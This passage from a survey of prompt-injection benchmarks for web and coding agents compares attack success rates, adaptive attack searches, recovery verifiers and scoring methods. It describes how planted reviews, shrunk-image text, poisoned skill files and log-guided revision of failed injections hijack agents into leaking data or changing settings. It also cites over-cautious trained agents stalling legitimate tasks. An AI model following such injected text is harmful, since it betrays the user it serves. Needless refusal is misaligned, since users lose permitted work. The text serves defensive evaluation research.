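Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment replayed fixed tool calls, with no model involved, to isolate the effects of resets and timing. When two runs shared a service, a write from one run changed the next run's result in 150 of 200 pairs. After a software-verified reset, this happened in none of 200 pairs. A delayed write could also make the score at the end of a run wrong. In all 150 trials with a delay, even one of 25 milliseconds, scoring immediately gave a different result from waiting for the write to finish. They built the delays and the shared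 service into the experiment, so the counts show how these errors arise but not how common they are.

If the delayed write were a payment to the attacker, immediate scoring would record the run as safe. The problem should be rare on a site generated from a state machine, where each action produces its next state directly. It matters more on copies of real websites, which may process orders or send emails in the background. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend waiting for these operations to finish, cancelling them and confirming the cancellation, or reporting the result as unresolved.

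### Five runs on the dentist's website

In the invented runs below, the patient wants reminders switched on. The attacker wants the agent to make the patient's profile public in runs 1 to 3, and to message the patient's phone number to a stranger in runs 4 and 5.

| Run | What the agent does | User goal reached | Attacker goal true at end | Earlier harm gone at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switches reminders on | yes | no | no earlier harm |
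| 2 | Makes the profile public and stops | no | yes | no |
| 3 | Makes the profile public, changes it back, switches reminders on | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | Messages the number, asks the stranger to delete it, switches reminders on | yes | yes | no |
| 5 | Messages the number, deletes the copy in the Sent folder, switches reminders on | yes | depends on the record checked | depends on the record checked |

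Runs 1 and 3 have the same result for the user and the attacker, and only the recovery verifier distinguishes them. In run 4 the agent tries to repair the damage, but the site has no way to unsend a message.

The result of run 5 depends on what the attacker verifier checks. If it checks the Sent folder, it finds nothing and the run counts as recovered, although the stranger still has the number. If it checks a record of delivered messages, the attack counts as successful. The state machine therefore needs a delivery variable that stays true after the agent deletes its copy of the message. Wu and colleagues tell designers to include only variables that affect task success or what the agent can reach later. That rule is sensible for training, but a site built this way might have no delivery record unless a user task requires one.

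The attack success rate at the end is either 40% or 60%, depending on which record the verifier checks. The share of runs in which the attacker's goal was met at some point is 80% either way, because run 5 only moves from one column to the other. Reporting this share as well would make a benchmark less sensitive to disagreements about what the agent has undone.

### When reversal should count as safety

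Run 3 is still a hijacking, because the agent pursued the attacker's goal. Whether it harmed the patient depends on what happened while the profile was public. If nobody viewed it, changing the setting back probably repaired everything. If the attacker had a program watching the profile, the program could have copied it within a few seconds. An access token is worse, because the attacker can use it before the agent deletes it. End-of-run scoring treats all these cases alike. A test could at least report how many steps the harmful state lasted, since the site already records its states.

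An agent can also undo one harm by causing another. It could remove the public profile by deleting the patient's account, and a verifier that checks only for a public profile would count this as a success. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, argue for this reason that it isn't enough to reach just any safe state. They asked people to compare written recovery plans for invented incidents and identified eight qualities that mattered to the participants, including speed, thoroughness, avoiding new harm and consulting the user. Participants tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones.

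But raters often disagreed about which plan was better. On 130 pairs of plans that two people rated separately, Cohen's kappa was only 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark could hardly rely on one person's opinion to decide whether a recovery was good enough to pass. Programs can reliably check narrower facts, such as whether the profile is private and the account still exists, and the quality of the recovery can be assessed separately.

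Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that start after the harm has occurred. Their method assumes that something has already detected the harm and handed control to the agent to repair it. In REEF, a hijacked agent has to notice by itself that something is wrong. An agent that does well on BackBench could therefore still fail to reverse any harm in a hijacking test.

It seems reasonable to count a reversal as safe for the user only if no outsider could have used the harmful state before the agent undid it and the repair broke nothing else. Even then, testers should record these runs separately from runs where the agent ignored the attack, because an agent that changes a setting and then changes it back may be unable to undo a payment.

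### What happened to eight agents

Huang and colleagues tested eight models in the same agent program. For each model and site, they did 100 runs with randomly chosen attacks and 100 with adaptively chosen ones, for a total of 7,200 runs per method. They also ran the user tasks without an attack.

| Average over eight models | No attack | Random attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker goal true at end | not reported | 15.24% | 20.36% |
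| User goal reached | 61.9% | 46.4% | 44.4% |

The paper doesn't report how many attacks the agents reversed. The software records reversed attacks separately from those that never took effect, but the results include only attacks that were still in effect at the end. The 20.36% is therefore a minimum for the share of runs in which the attacker's goal was true at some point, and the true share could be slightly or much higher.

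The paper reports how often agents engaged with the first injected element, such as a button or link that leads towards the attacker's goal. The software records the click and the resulting page change, so this measurement needs no judge. The rate covers only attacks placed on pages, whereas the success rates below also include attacks appended to the user's request.

| Model | Success, random attacks | Success, adaptive attacks | Engaged with first element, adaptive attacks |
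|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 41.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 31.7% | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1% | 17.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 16.4% | 17.0% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0% | 15.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 11.6% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.8% | 10.1% | 50.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Average | 15.24% | 20.36% | 43.5% |

Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 15.2% of the time, even though it almost never clicked an injected element, because some attacks were appended to the user's request. Across all models, attacks in the user's request succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the four kinds placed on pages succeeded 13.9% to 17.8% of the time. No kind of page attack succeeded in more than 0.5% of runs against GPT-6.1 Sol or more than 2.3% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Almost all successes against these two models came from text appended to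 the user's request, which a stranger who can only post on a website couldn't add. The average success rate of 20.36% is therefore too high an estimate for indirect prompt injection on these sites.

Engagement is similar to the intermediate attack success rate, but an attack can succeed without the model clicking the first element. Ordinary-looking injected text achieved the attacker's goal in 2.2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the model never clicked that element in those runs.

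Agents engaged with pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacks succeeded in only 17.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents may abandon the attacker's path after the first click. Agents may also have got lost, since about a third of the attacker goals need at least ten actions, or they may have completed the goal and then undone it. Without a count of reversals, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from agents undoing their actions.

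There is also no figure for how often the attacker's goal was met in the clean runs. This matters most for the browsing goals, where an agent could end up on the attacker's page by accident.

### Fixed or adaptive attacks

A fixed test set gives every model the same attacks, while an adaptive one uses the outcomes of earlier runs to choose later attacks within a set budget. In REEF, the budget is 100 runs per model and site, and the random and adaptive methods use the same sequence of user tasks. This makes the comparison fairer than if the adaptive attacker got more attempts.

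The adaptive method's advantage of about five percentage points is an average over very different models. It had 369 more successes than random selection, and 142 of them (38%) were against GPT-4o, by far the oldest model in the test. Without GPT-4o, the success rates would be 17.4% for the adaptive method and 13.8% for random selection.

For a single model, chance can account for much of the difference between adaptive and random attacks. Huang and colleagues ran the adaptive test three times on Qwen3-VL and got success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. Their main results compare the 14.6% with 11.6% for random attacks, but the three runs average 12.6%, only one point above random. They also removed parts of the adaptive method one at a time and got rates of 10.3%, 11.3% and 12.0%. They conclude that every part helps, but they compare these rates with the 14.6% run. The contributions would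 look much smaller against either of the other full runs, and the 11.0% run scored below two of the three versions with a part missing.

The adaptive and random methods may also have used different mixes of attacks. The paper breaks down results by kind of attack for the adaptive method but not for the random one. If the adaptive method put more of its attacks into the user's request, where they work best, its success rate would rise even if the attacks themselves were no better.

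Fixed sets of attacks are better for comparing models, or versions of the same model, because differences in score can't come from differences in the attacks. However, developers can train a model to resist a published set without making it much safer against new attacks. Adaptive tests are closer to what a persistent attacker would do, but each model faces different attacks and the score depends on the attack budget. Earlier results also determine later attacks, so the runs aren't independent and ordinary confidence intervals may be too narrow. A tester could get some of both benefits by saving the attacks that an adaptive search finds and running the same set on every model.

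### Restoring a checkpoint

In REEF, only the agent can undo harm during a run. In other designs, the surrounding software can save copies of the state, called checkpoints, and restore one after an attack. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a coding agent instead of a web agent. Its software saves the agent's memory and tool descriptions after every user query. It records a digital fingerprint of each copy on separate protected hardware, so that nobody can secretly replace the copy.

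In ten trials, the agent read a software release notice in which an attacker had planted an instruction. The instruction entered the agent's memory at step 3 of 5. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra examined the saved history and correctly identified step 3 as the point of entry in all ten trials. The recovery software then restored the copy from step 2 and blocked the agent from resuming the later state. Recovery took a median of 1.80 seconds, excluding the examination of the history. Without this protection, the planted text stayed in the agent's memory in all ten trials.

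With ten successes in ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as 72%. GPT-6 Astra also raised no false alarms in ten sessions without planted text, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 28%. In another ten trials, the attacker changed a file that the agent later read, and recovery again worked every time.

Recovery in this experiment means only that the planted text is gone from the agent's memory, not that anything the agent did in the outside world is undone. If the agent had already sent a private document to the attacker, restoring step 2 wouldn't bring it back. Jin and colleagues also point out that restoring a checkpoint discards legitimate changes made after it, which the user then has to redo.

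An agent that reverses its own action could still be diverted again. In run 3 on the dentist's website, the agent made the profile private again, but the planted text may still be in its history. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would remove the text but leave the profile public if the agent hadn't already changed it back. The restored agent might have no record of changing the setting, which would make it less likely to repair the damage.

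A web agent would need both kinds of recovery, and a test would have to score them separately. If the software restores the agent and the site before the verifiers run, a hijacked agent looks as safe as one that ignored the attack. The tester should run the attacker verifier both before and after the restoration.

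## What the agent, the attacker and the tester can see

If the tester's program detects no booking after an attacker plants a review on the dentist's website, the agent may have ignored the review. The agent's software may also have dropped the review before the model read the page, or the attacker may have posted it where the agent never looked. Or the agent may have booked an appointment that the program missed. What reaches the model, what the attacker knows and what the tester records are separate settings, and changing any of them can change the measured hijacking rate even if the model and the site stay the same.

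### Four views of one page

A website sends the browser HTML, the code that holds a page's text, structure and styling. Some agents read a filtered version of the HTML. Others read Markdown, plain text with light formatting marks, or the accessibility tree, a list of the page's headings, links and buttons that browsers build for screen readers. Others work from screenshots.

Converting a web page into input for the model can lose text. A converter may drop elements that the page hides from human visitors, and an ordinary screenshot shows only the part of the page on screen. Many programs also cut long pages at a fixed length, so the fortieth review on a product page may never reach the model. Suppose an agent follows instructions planted in a review in 30% of the runs where the model receives them, but the converter removes the review in 40% of all runs. The tester then measures a hijacking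 rate of 18% (0.6 × 30%). If the agent uses the same converter in everyday use, the lower rate reflects real protection, but that protection would disappear with a converter that kept the review. Testers should save exactly what the model received, search it for the planted text, and report the hijacking rate both for all runs and for the runs where the model received the text.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built a dataset of 38,675 pairs of pages that keeps the content the same across four views. The pages in each pair differ only in whether the injection is present. Of the injections, 32,187 come from real websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injected text unchanged, rewrote the page around it to protect privacy, and produced all four views from the same HTML. If the injection didn't survive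 in every view, or a clean page looked malicious in any of them, they moved the injection and tried again, up to three times.

The filter still excluded about 30% of the rewritten pages from real websites. It makes comparisons between views fair, but it also removes the injections that conversion destroys, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often conversion protects an agent. The dataset also has few injections of the kind that automatic filters miss, because it was built from pages that a classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged.

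The way a page is presented to a model affects detection even when the whole injection is included. The table shows how often three models flagged attacked and clean pages when asked to detect injections. The percentages of attacked pages flagged are calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Model | Accessibility tree: attacked pages flagged | Accessibility tree: clean pages flagged | Screenshot: attacked pages flagged | Screenshot: clean pages flagged |
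|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90% | 26% | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 71% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 39% | 25% | 7% |

GPT-5.4 nano missed three quarters of the injections in screenshots, while Flash-Lite's performance barely dropped. Haiku's 98% detection rate means little because it also flagged 71% of the clean pages. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but worse on Markdown, so a ranking from one view may not hold in another. Chen and colleagues compared views only for detection, so their results don't show how much the hijacking rate changes with the view.

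The order of the text in the model's input also matters, though few benchmark users would think to report it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on *AgentDojo*'s simulated banking tools. The agent followed the attacker in 48% of episodes when the tool descriptions came at the start of the input, and in 29% when they came after the newest tool output. The model and tasks were the same in both cases.

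### Noticing an instruction and acting on it

An agent can read a planted instruction, mention it and carry on with the user's task. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores noticing an instruction separately from acting on it. The paper studies images in which a model finds hidden text only after software has shrunk the image, which many systems do automatically.

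The first test covered image reading alone, using 300 images that combined 30 hidden texts with 10 kinds of scene. The attack succeeded if the model reported the hidden text at a smaller size but not at 512 × 512 pixels. Across four models, it succeeded in an average of 58.75% of cases at 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. The attack therefore depends mostly on how much the agent's software shrinks images, which an outside tester often can't see.

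Each image then appeared on a web page with a fixed layout, beside two text fields, a menu, three harmless buttons and ten elements controlled by the attacker. The agent counted as noticing the text if it stated the hidden words in its reasoning or final answer. It counted as acting if it used one of the attacker's elements or typed text that served the attacker. The paper compares the new images with a baseline set, but doesn't say how the baseline images were made for this test.

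| Agent | Images | Noticed | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | baseline | 37.33% | 2.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | new | 67.67% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o | baseline | 12.67% | 1.67% |
| GPT-4o | new | 30.33% | 3.67% |

The new images made both agents much more likely to notice the text, but the evidence that the images changed the agents' behaviour is weak. With 300 cases per row, Gemini acted on the text in 12 runs, up from 7, and GPT-4o in 11, up from 5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 35% of the time for Gemini and 20% for GPT-4o. Gemini noticed the text more than twice as often as GPT-4o but acted on it about equally often, so a tester who measured only whether agents noticed the text would conclude that Gemini was far more vulnerable.

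Neither rate is a good estimate for ordinary use, because the user had asked the agent to look for hidden text in the image and to use the page's controls. An agent with an everyday task would probably notice less. An agent that pressed one of the attacker's buttons may have thought it was doing what the user had asked. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they found some influence on agents but not reliable hijacking.

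Chen and colleagues tested whether models can detect the injections they follow. They gave 15 models each attacked page twice, once with a request to detect injections and once with an ordinary task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model had flagged that page in the detection test. The models flagged about 79% of all attacked pages on average, so they flagged the pages whose injections they followed nearly as often as attacked pages in general. This suggests that being able to detect injections on request does little to protect an agent during another task. The comparison is rough because the models that followed injections most often count more heavily in the 74% figure.

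### What the attacker knows

Knowing the user's task helps an attacker decide what to write and where to put it. On *WASP*'s copied sites, the tester sends the agent straight to the page with the planted text, so this knowledge can improve only the wording. Placement may matter more on a large site. The longest *WebTrap* site has up to 2,047 pages, and an agent that goes directly to the user's answer sees 11 of them. That agent would see text on a randomly chosen page about 0.5% of the time, but would always see text on the start page.

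Evtimov and colleagues criticise earlier tests for giving the attacker too much power. *WebTrap*'s own attacker can see only the permitted region and the link out of it. The attacker also doesn't know the user's task and has to guess which steps the agent will need beyond the link.

| Knowledge | *WebTrap*'s own attack | *WASP*'s task-aware attack | *WASP*'s task-blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's task | no | yes | no |
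| Map of the permitted region | yes | not used | not used |
| Inside of the restricted region | no | not used | not used |

Hiding the site's interior from the attacker is realistic for a company's private system but stricter than necessary for GitLab, where anyone can open an account and study the menus. Knowledge of the menus would mainly help a diverted agent finish the attacker's goal, and *WebTrap* had already made the steps toward that goal easy.

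*WebTrap* also ran *WASP*'s two attacks side by side on its own graph. These are the single-trial results for the 24 GitLab cases at each path depth:

| Path depth | Task-aware: began | Task-aware: completed | Task-blind: began | Task-blind: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 22 | 14 | 21 | 8 |

Knowing the user's task helped the attacker little on this graph. In the larger count, which includes the Reddit cases and three trials of each case, the task-aware attack succeeded in 33 of 126 runs at depth 10 and the task-blind attack in 30. At depth 8 the task-blind attack succeeded more often, in 18 runs compared with 12. In the smaller count the task-aware attack did better in every comparison, most clearly in completed attacks at depth 10. In *WASP*'s own tests, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet began the attack much less often when the attacker didn't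 know the user's task. The difference may come from the model, the site or the easier chains of pages.

*WebTrap*'s attack completed more GitLab cases than either *WASP* attack at every depth. This doesn't show that a map helps an attacker more than the user's request does, because *WebTrap*'s attack also used up to three planted texts instead of one, and a language model wrote them to suit each page. A fair test of the map would keep the wording and number of texts fixed and change only their positions.

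Seeing how earlier attempts failed may help an attacker most. Chen and colleagues replayed their collected injections against seven agents on 1,024 tasks, and the injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. They then had other models read a record of each failed run and revise the injection, for up to 64 attempts. The share of tasks with at least one success rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five. A real attacker can't usually read a victim's log, but may be able to run the same agent privately.

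Part of the rise could come from trying 64 times instead of once. If attempts were independent, repeating the original injections 64 times would succeed at least once on at most 27% of tasks for GPT-5.5, so revision must account for much of its 65.23%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives up to 73%, which is more than the revised attacks achieved, so repetition alone could explain the rise. Replaying the original injections 64 times would show how much the revisions helped.

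### Three records the tester can score

A tester can check whether the agent entered a restricted region, check whether the site's stored state changed, or use a language model to classify whether the agent's reasoning shows compliance with the injected instructions. Each method misses some hijackings and counts some normal runs as hijackings.

| What the tester checks | Likely false positive | Likely false negative |
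|---|---|---|
| Crossing the bridge | a lost agent clicks the link | the agent does the harm on a permitted page |
| Change in the site's state | the agent makes the same change by mistake | the agent stops halfway or does almost what the attacker asked |
| Judge reading the reasoning | the agent discusses the planted text and rejects it | the agent complies without mentioning it |

Some attacks alter only the agent's answer, such as a planted review that makes it recommend a bad dentist, and a tester can't detect them by looking for a crossing or a state change. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive test, revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks where the attacker wanted a false answer and 7.90% of those where the attacker wanted a stored change. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. Judging from these rates, about 90% of the successful attacks on Sonnet 5 affected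 only the answer, so a tester who checked only the site's state would have missed them.

Strict state checks also miss near successes. Jia and colleagues scored the same *AgentDojo* runs in two ways. The benchmark's official check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal in full. Their own label counts any harmful call that contains one of the attacker's identifiers, such as an account number. On the banking tasks, 34% of attacks succeeded under the official check and 48% under the looser label. Some of the additional cases were transfers to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, which the official check treats as failures even though the money was sent. The looser label can't distinguish an attack from ordinary work when the attacker's identifier also appears in the user's request, so Jia and colleagues had to leave such cases out.

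A judge that reads an agent's reasoning can catch it when it is about to comply, which isn't possible with the other two records. But an agent may mention the injection only to reject it. In banking cases where repeated runs had different outcomes, most of the runs that complied discussed the planted text early in their reasoning, and so did nearly half of those that resisted.

An agent can also comply when its reasoning so far doesn't mention the attacker's task. In the first half of its reasoning in one run, the agent concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, and it didn't mention a password. It then changed the account password as the attacker wanted. All six judges that read this half of the reasoning rated compliance very unlikely. The judge in *WASP* should miss fewer such cases because it also sees the agent's actions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 separated complying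 from resisting runs almost perfectly when they judged the agent's actual tool calls, but by then it was too late to stop the call. GPT-4o was much worse at distinguishing calls planted by the attacker from calls requested by the user.

It is probably best to record the judge's verdict, whether the agent crossed the bridge, and whether it changed anything, then look at the runs where these disagree. If the judge reports compliance but the agent did neither, the agent may have abandoned the attempt, failed, or only talked about the planted text.

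### Repeating a run from the moment of exposure

All these records describe one run, and the same agent might have acted differently on a second try. To find out how much depends on chance, Jia and colleagues replay the recorded tool calls in a fresh environment up to the point where the agent first reads the injection. They verify that the model's input matches the original character for character, then let the agent continue freely to the end of the episode. They do this several times, producing one continuation, or branch, each time.

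Suppose an agent on the dentist's website first reads the planted review at step 4. The tester replays steps 1 to 3 and runs 20 branches, and the agent books the appointment in 18 of them. Its estimated chance of compliance from this point is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{18}{20} = 0.90$$

with a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. Here $s$ is the exposure state, meaning everything in the model's input when it first reads the injection. A benchmark that ran this case once would record resistance about one time in ten. Two single runs would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

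Now add a second case, with a different review, in which the agent books in only 2 of 20 branches. Over both cases it complies half the time. To see how much of the outcome was settled when the agent read the text, Jia and colleagues compare the variation between states with the total variation:

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

The overall compliance rate $\bar{y}$ is 0.5, so the denominator is 0.25. The two rates, 0.9 and 0.1, each differ from the average by 0.4, so the numerator is 0.4² = 0.16 and $V$ is 0.64. A correction for the limited number of branches lowers this to about 0.62. $V$ would be 1 if the agent always booked in one case and never in the other, and 0 if it booked half the time in both, but the score on an ordinary benchmark would be 50% in all three situations.

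The study used eight branches per state for most models when they did not write out their reasoning, and four when they did. All the cases came from *AgentDojo*, where agents call tools but don't operate a browser.

| Model and tasks | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on | $V$, reasoning off | $V$, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four environments | 42% | 32% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
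| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and Slack | 13% | 12% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without reasoning, whether Qwen3-8B would be hijacked was largely determined by the time it finished reading. With reasoning, the outcome depended much more on what it wrote next, and $V$ fell by 0.22 to 0.38 (95% interval). The fall was similar for Nemotron, but Gemini's could be due to chance, and SmolLM3's $V$ didn't change. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B safer and Nemotron and Gemini less safe, so it isn't a dependable defence.

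Jia and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short at several points and ran four continuations from each to see when its decision formed. In the banking cases that could go either way, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variation in outcome that remained when the agent was exposed to the injection, and the first 70% settled 62%. The decision seems to form gradually, so a warning early in the reasoning might still change it, though the study didn't test this.

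One run per case is often enough for testers to estimate a rough overall rate, but not to decide which cases are dangerous or whether a defence has a small effect. Two runs from the same state agreed in 90% to 99% of cases for most models without reasoning, but in only 65% to 94% of cases with reasoning. In three of the four environments, Qwen3-8B with reasoning needed 3 to 11 runs per case for a majority vote to have a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome. Averages over a whole benchmark were much steadier, varying by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between repeats.

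Branching also prevents low rates caused by agents never reaching the planted text, which happened often in Rashidi's experiment. On the *WebTrap* graph, replay would be simple because the pages never change. On a copied shop or GitLab, the tester would have to restore the site's database and the browser exactly, including anything still running in the background.

### Pages the agent should obey

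An agent that ignored every instruction on a page would resist every planted one, but it would be nearly useless because websites tell visitors to enter a code from their email, accept terms or fill in one form before another. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when training against injections goes too far. In one example, the user asked the agent to change a password and finish without further help. The original model fetched the verification code with its tools and completed the change, but the model trained to resist injections stopped and asked the user for the code.

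A test whose pages contain no legitimate instructions can't reveal this fault. Dhouib and colleagues compared the open model Gemma-4-12B before and after two kinds of protective training. One of the benchmarks they used, *AgentDyn*, mixes planted instructions with legitimate ones that the agent must follow to finish the task.

| Gemma-4-12B | *AgentDojo*: clean tasks completed | *AgentDojo*: attacks succeeded | *AgentDyn*: clean tasks completed | *AgentDyn*: attacks succeeded |
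|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++, an earlier method | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

The two defences look equally good if judged only by attack success. SecAlign++ reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks by about 7 percentage points on *AgentDojo* and 16 on *AgentDyn*. But the model's score on WorkBench, a set of office tasks without attacks, rose from 55.9% to 66.0%. That fits the explanation that training made the model less likely to follow instructions from tools, although the benchmarks differ in other ways too. A second model, Nemotron, lost less than three points on *AgentDyn* with SecAlign++.

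RAISED trains a model to behave on an attacked page as the original model behaved on the clean one. Some of the training tasks deliberately require the model to follow legitimate instructions from a tool. This training goal also gives testers a sensible target for the attack success rate, which is the rate at which the original model would reach the attacker's goal by accident on a clean page. But Dhouib and colleagues used fixed attacks, so the attack success rates near 1% don't show how the model would do against an attacker who revises the text after each failure.

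Defences that screen pages instead of retraining the agent can also raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues' clean pages contain ordinary instructions, such as button labels and help text, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of these pages as attacks, depending on the view. If the software blocked every flagged page and errors were independent, an agent that had to read ten such pages would get through all of them only about a fifth of the time.

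Like some other tests, the *WebTrap* graph contains no legitimate instructions. Each user task is to find a fact, which an agent can do by following links while ignoring every instruction in the page text. A tester could add cases in which the travel site asks the guest to confirm a booking number before it shows the kitchen rules. Ideally, a stranger would make a similar request in a comment in a matched case, so that the agent had to judge who was asking and whether the step served the user's task.

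## Whether results hold for newer models and for agents in use

Many of the high hijacking rates were measured on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which few people would now choose to run a web agent. Newer models may have learned to resist planted text in general, or only the kinds their developers trained them on. Agents may also behave differently on a test site than on the pages real users send them to.

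### Published attacks on two newer models

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested handwritten imitations of several published attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The tests use eight small self-hosted websites, including a staff portal, a shop and an email service. Each attack contains a distinctive marker, such as an invented web address or staff number. A program counts the attack as successful if the agent types the marker, opens the address or makes a forbidden change.

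No attack succeeded in 140 multi-step runs on the two models. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.60% at the 95% confidence level. Of the full benchmark's 793 runs, 564 were one-step tasks on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Attacks on those tasks succeeded about 6% and 7% of the time, nearly always by falsely telling the agent that its task was already finished. These results show that the program can detect a successful attack.

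The runs on the newer models came from four tests. These are the attacked runs, without a banking task that Saban excluded:

| What the test varied | Models | Attacked runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of attack | both | 32 | 0 |
| Page elements such as labels and buttons | both | 40 | 0 |
| The agent's standing instructions | Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 0 |
| Texts modelled on published attacks | both | 40 | 0 |

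The counts add up to 136, so the 140 runs appear to include four with no attack. Excluding those four hardly changes the upper limit. A bigger limitation is that only 40 runs used texts modelled on published attacks, and for those alone the upper limit is about 9%. Those runs were split among ten texts, four runs each. Saban lists "0/40" beside *WASP*, but only one of the ten texts is labelled as an imitation of it, and zero successes in four runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 60%.

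The excluded banking task asked the agent to read an account balance. Each model was attacked eight times on it and followed the attack once. In both cases a banner falsely marked the task as complete, and the agent stopped without giving a balance. Saban left the task out because its answer key was out of date, listing $12,450 when the page showed $8,432.67. The outdated key makes the user-task score worthless, but it doesn't affect whether the banner stopped the agent. The two cases look like real successes for the attacker, even if they did little harm. Saban calls the exclusion conservative, although it lowers the rate from 2 in 158 to zero. The paper reports both figures, and with the banking task included the upper limit is 4.49%, still far below most of the older rates.

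GPT-5.4 never finished the email task in its ten runs with the imitated attacks, because it ran out of steps. Saban therefore also counts successful attacks among only the runs in which the agent completed the user's task. There were none in 28 runs, which gives an upper limit of about 12% on the success rate. This count still doesn't show that the agents could have done what the attacker wanted. *Harness Matters* (2026) applies a stricter rule. It pairs each attack with a harmless task that needs the same kind of interaction, such as a download or a permission request, and counts a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent can do the harmless task.

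Saban also varied the agent's standing instructions, from no safety advice to a warning that all page content is untrusted. One version told the agent to follow any instructions or notices on the page. Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack under all four versions, and Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training, not its instructions. This is plausible, but each version had only about six of the 24 runs, too few to rule out even a large difference between versions. In an earlier round, before Saban fixed a software error, one attack succeeded against the agent with no safety advice, but it didn't succeed in the rerun.

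### Five tries at a better attack

Tests with fixed attack texts reveal little about how a model would fare against an attacker who keeps trying. Saban added a small automated search, which appends random fragments of text to a hand-written attack and keeps whichever addition works best. The search made five tries at each of ten combinations of task and attack per model. None of the 100 runs succeeded, and the search cost about $10.

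Five tries would be few for any search, and this one got almost no useful feedback. Each try scored 1 if the agent obeyed and 0 if it didn't, so a run of zeros gave no basis for choosing one addition over another, and the search was in effect making five random guesses. Saban calls the result a ceiling in one place and a floor in another, and warns that a fully trained attacker might well succeed.

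Chen and colleagues' adaptive test also supports the warning. Its repeatedly revised attacks succeeded on many tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which are both newer than the models Saban tested. Many of those successes only changed the agent's answer, which Saban's markers would often miss, but some made a lasting change that the attacker wanted.

### Much higher rates on coding agents

The same two models were hijacked far more often as coding agents. Saban's second benchmark, SkillBench, gives the agent a skill file, which contains instructions a developer might download for a type of task. The attacker hides a harmful step, such as copying the user's code to an outside server, among the ordinary ones. On Sonnet 4.6, one file succeeded in all 40 runs and two others in none of their combined 80, so the 33% average that Saban reports comes entirely from one file. GPT-5.4 carried out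 the harmful step in 79 of 100 runs with the most effective file, and in 67% of runs across six files.

Saban attributes the difference in rates to developers training their models heavily against injections in web pages and much less against injections in skill files. The difference is real, but the explanation is a guess about training data that outsiders can't inspect. The two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, attacker's goals and attack texts, not only in their setting as Saban argues, and a language model judged the coding runs.

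An agent is also supposed to follow a skill file but treat a product review only as information. Saban replies that in both cases an innocent user relies on material from a hostile stranger. That is true of the user, but the agent has a much better reason to obey the skill file.

Coding is sometimes the safer setting. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the document describing the developer's tests of the model) that an attack in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, while a single attempt against an agent that worked from the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. Where the planted text appears and how the agent is meant to treat it may matter more than whether the agent is coding or browsing.

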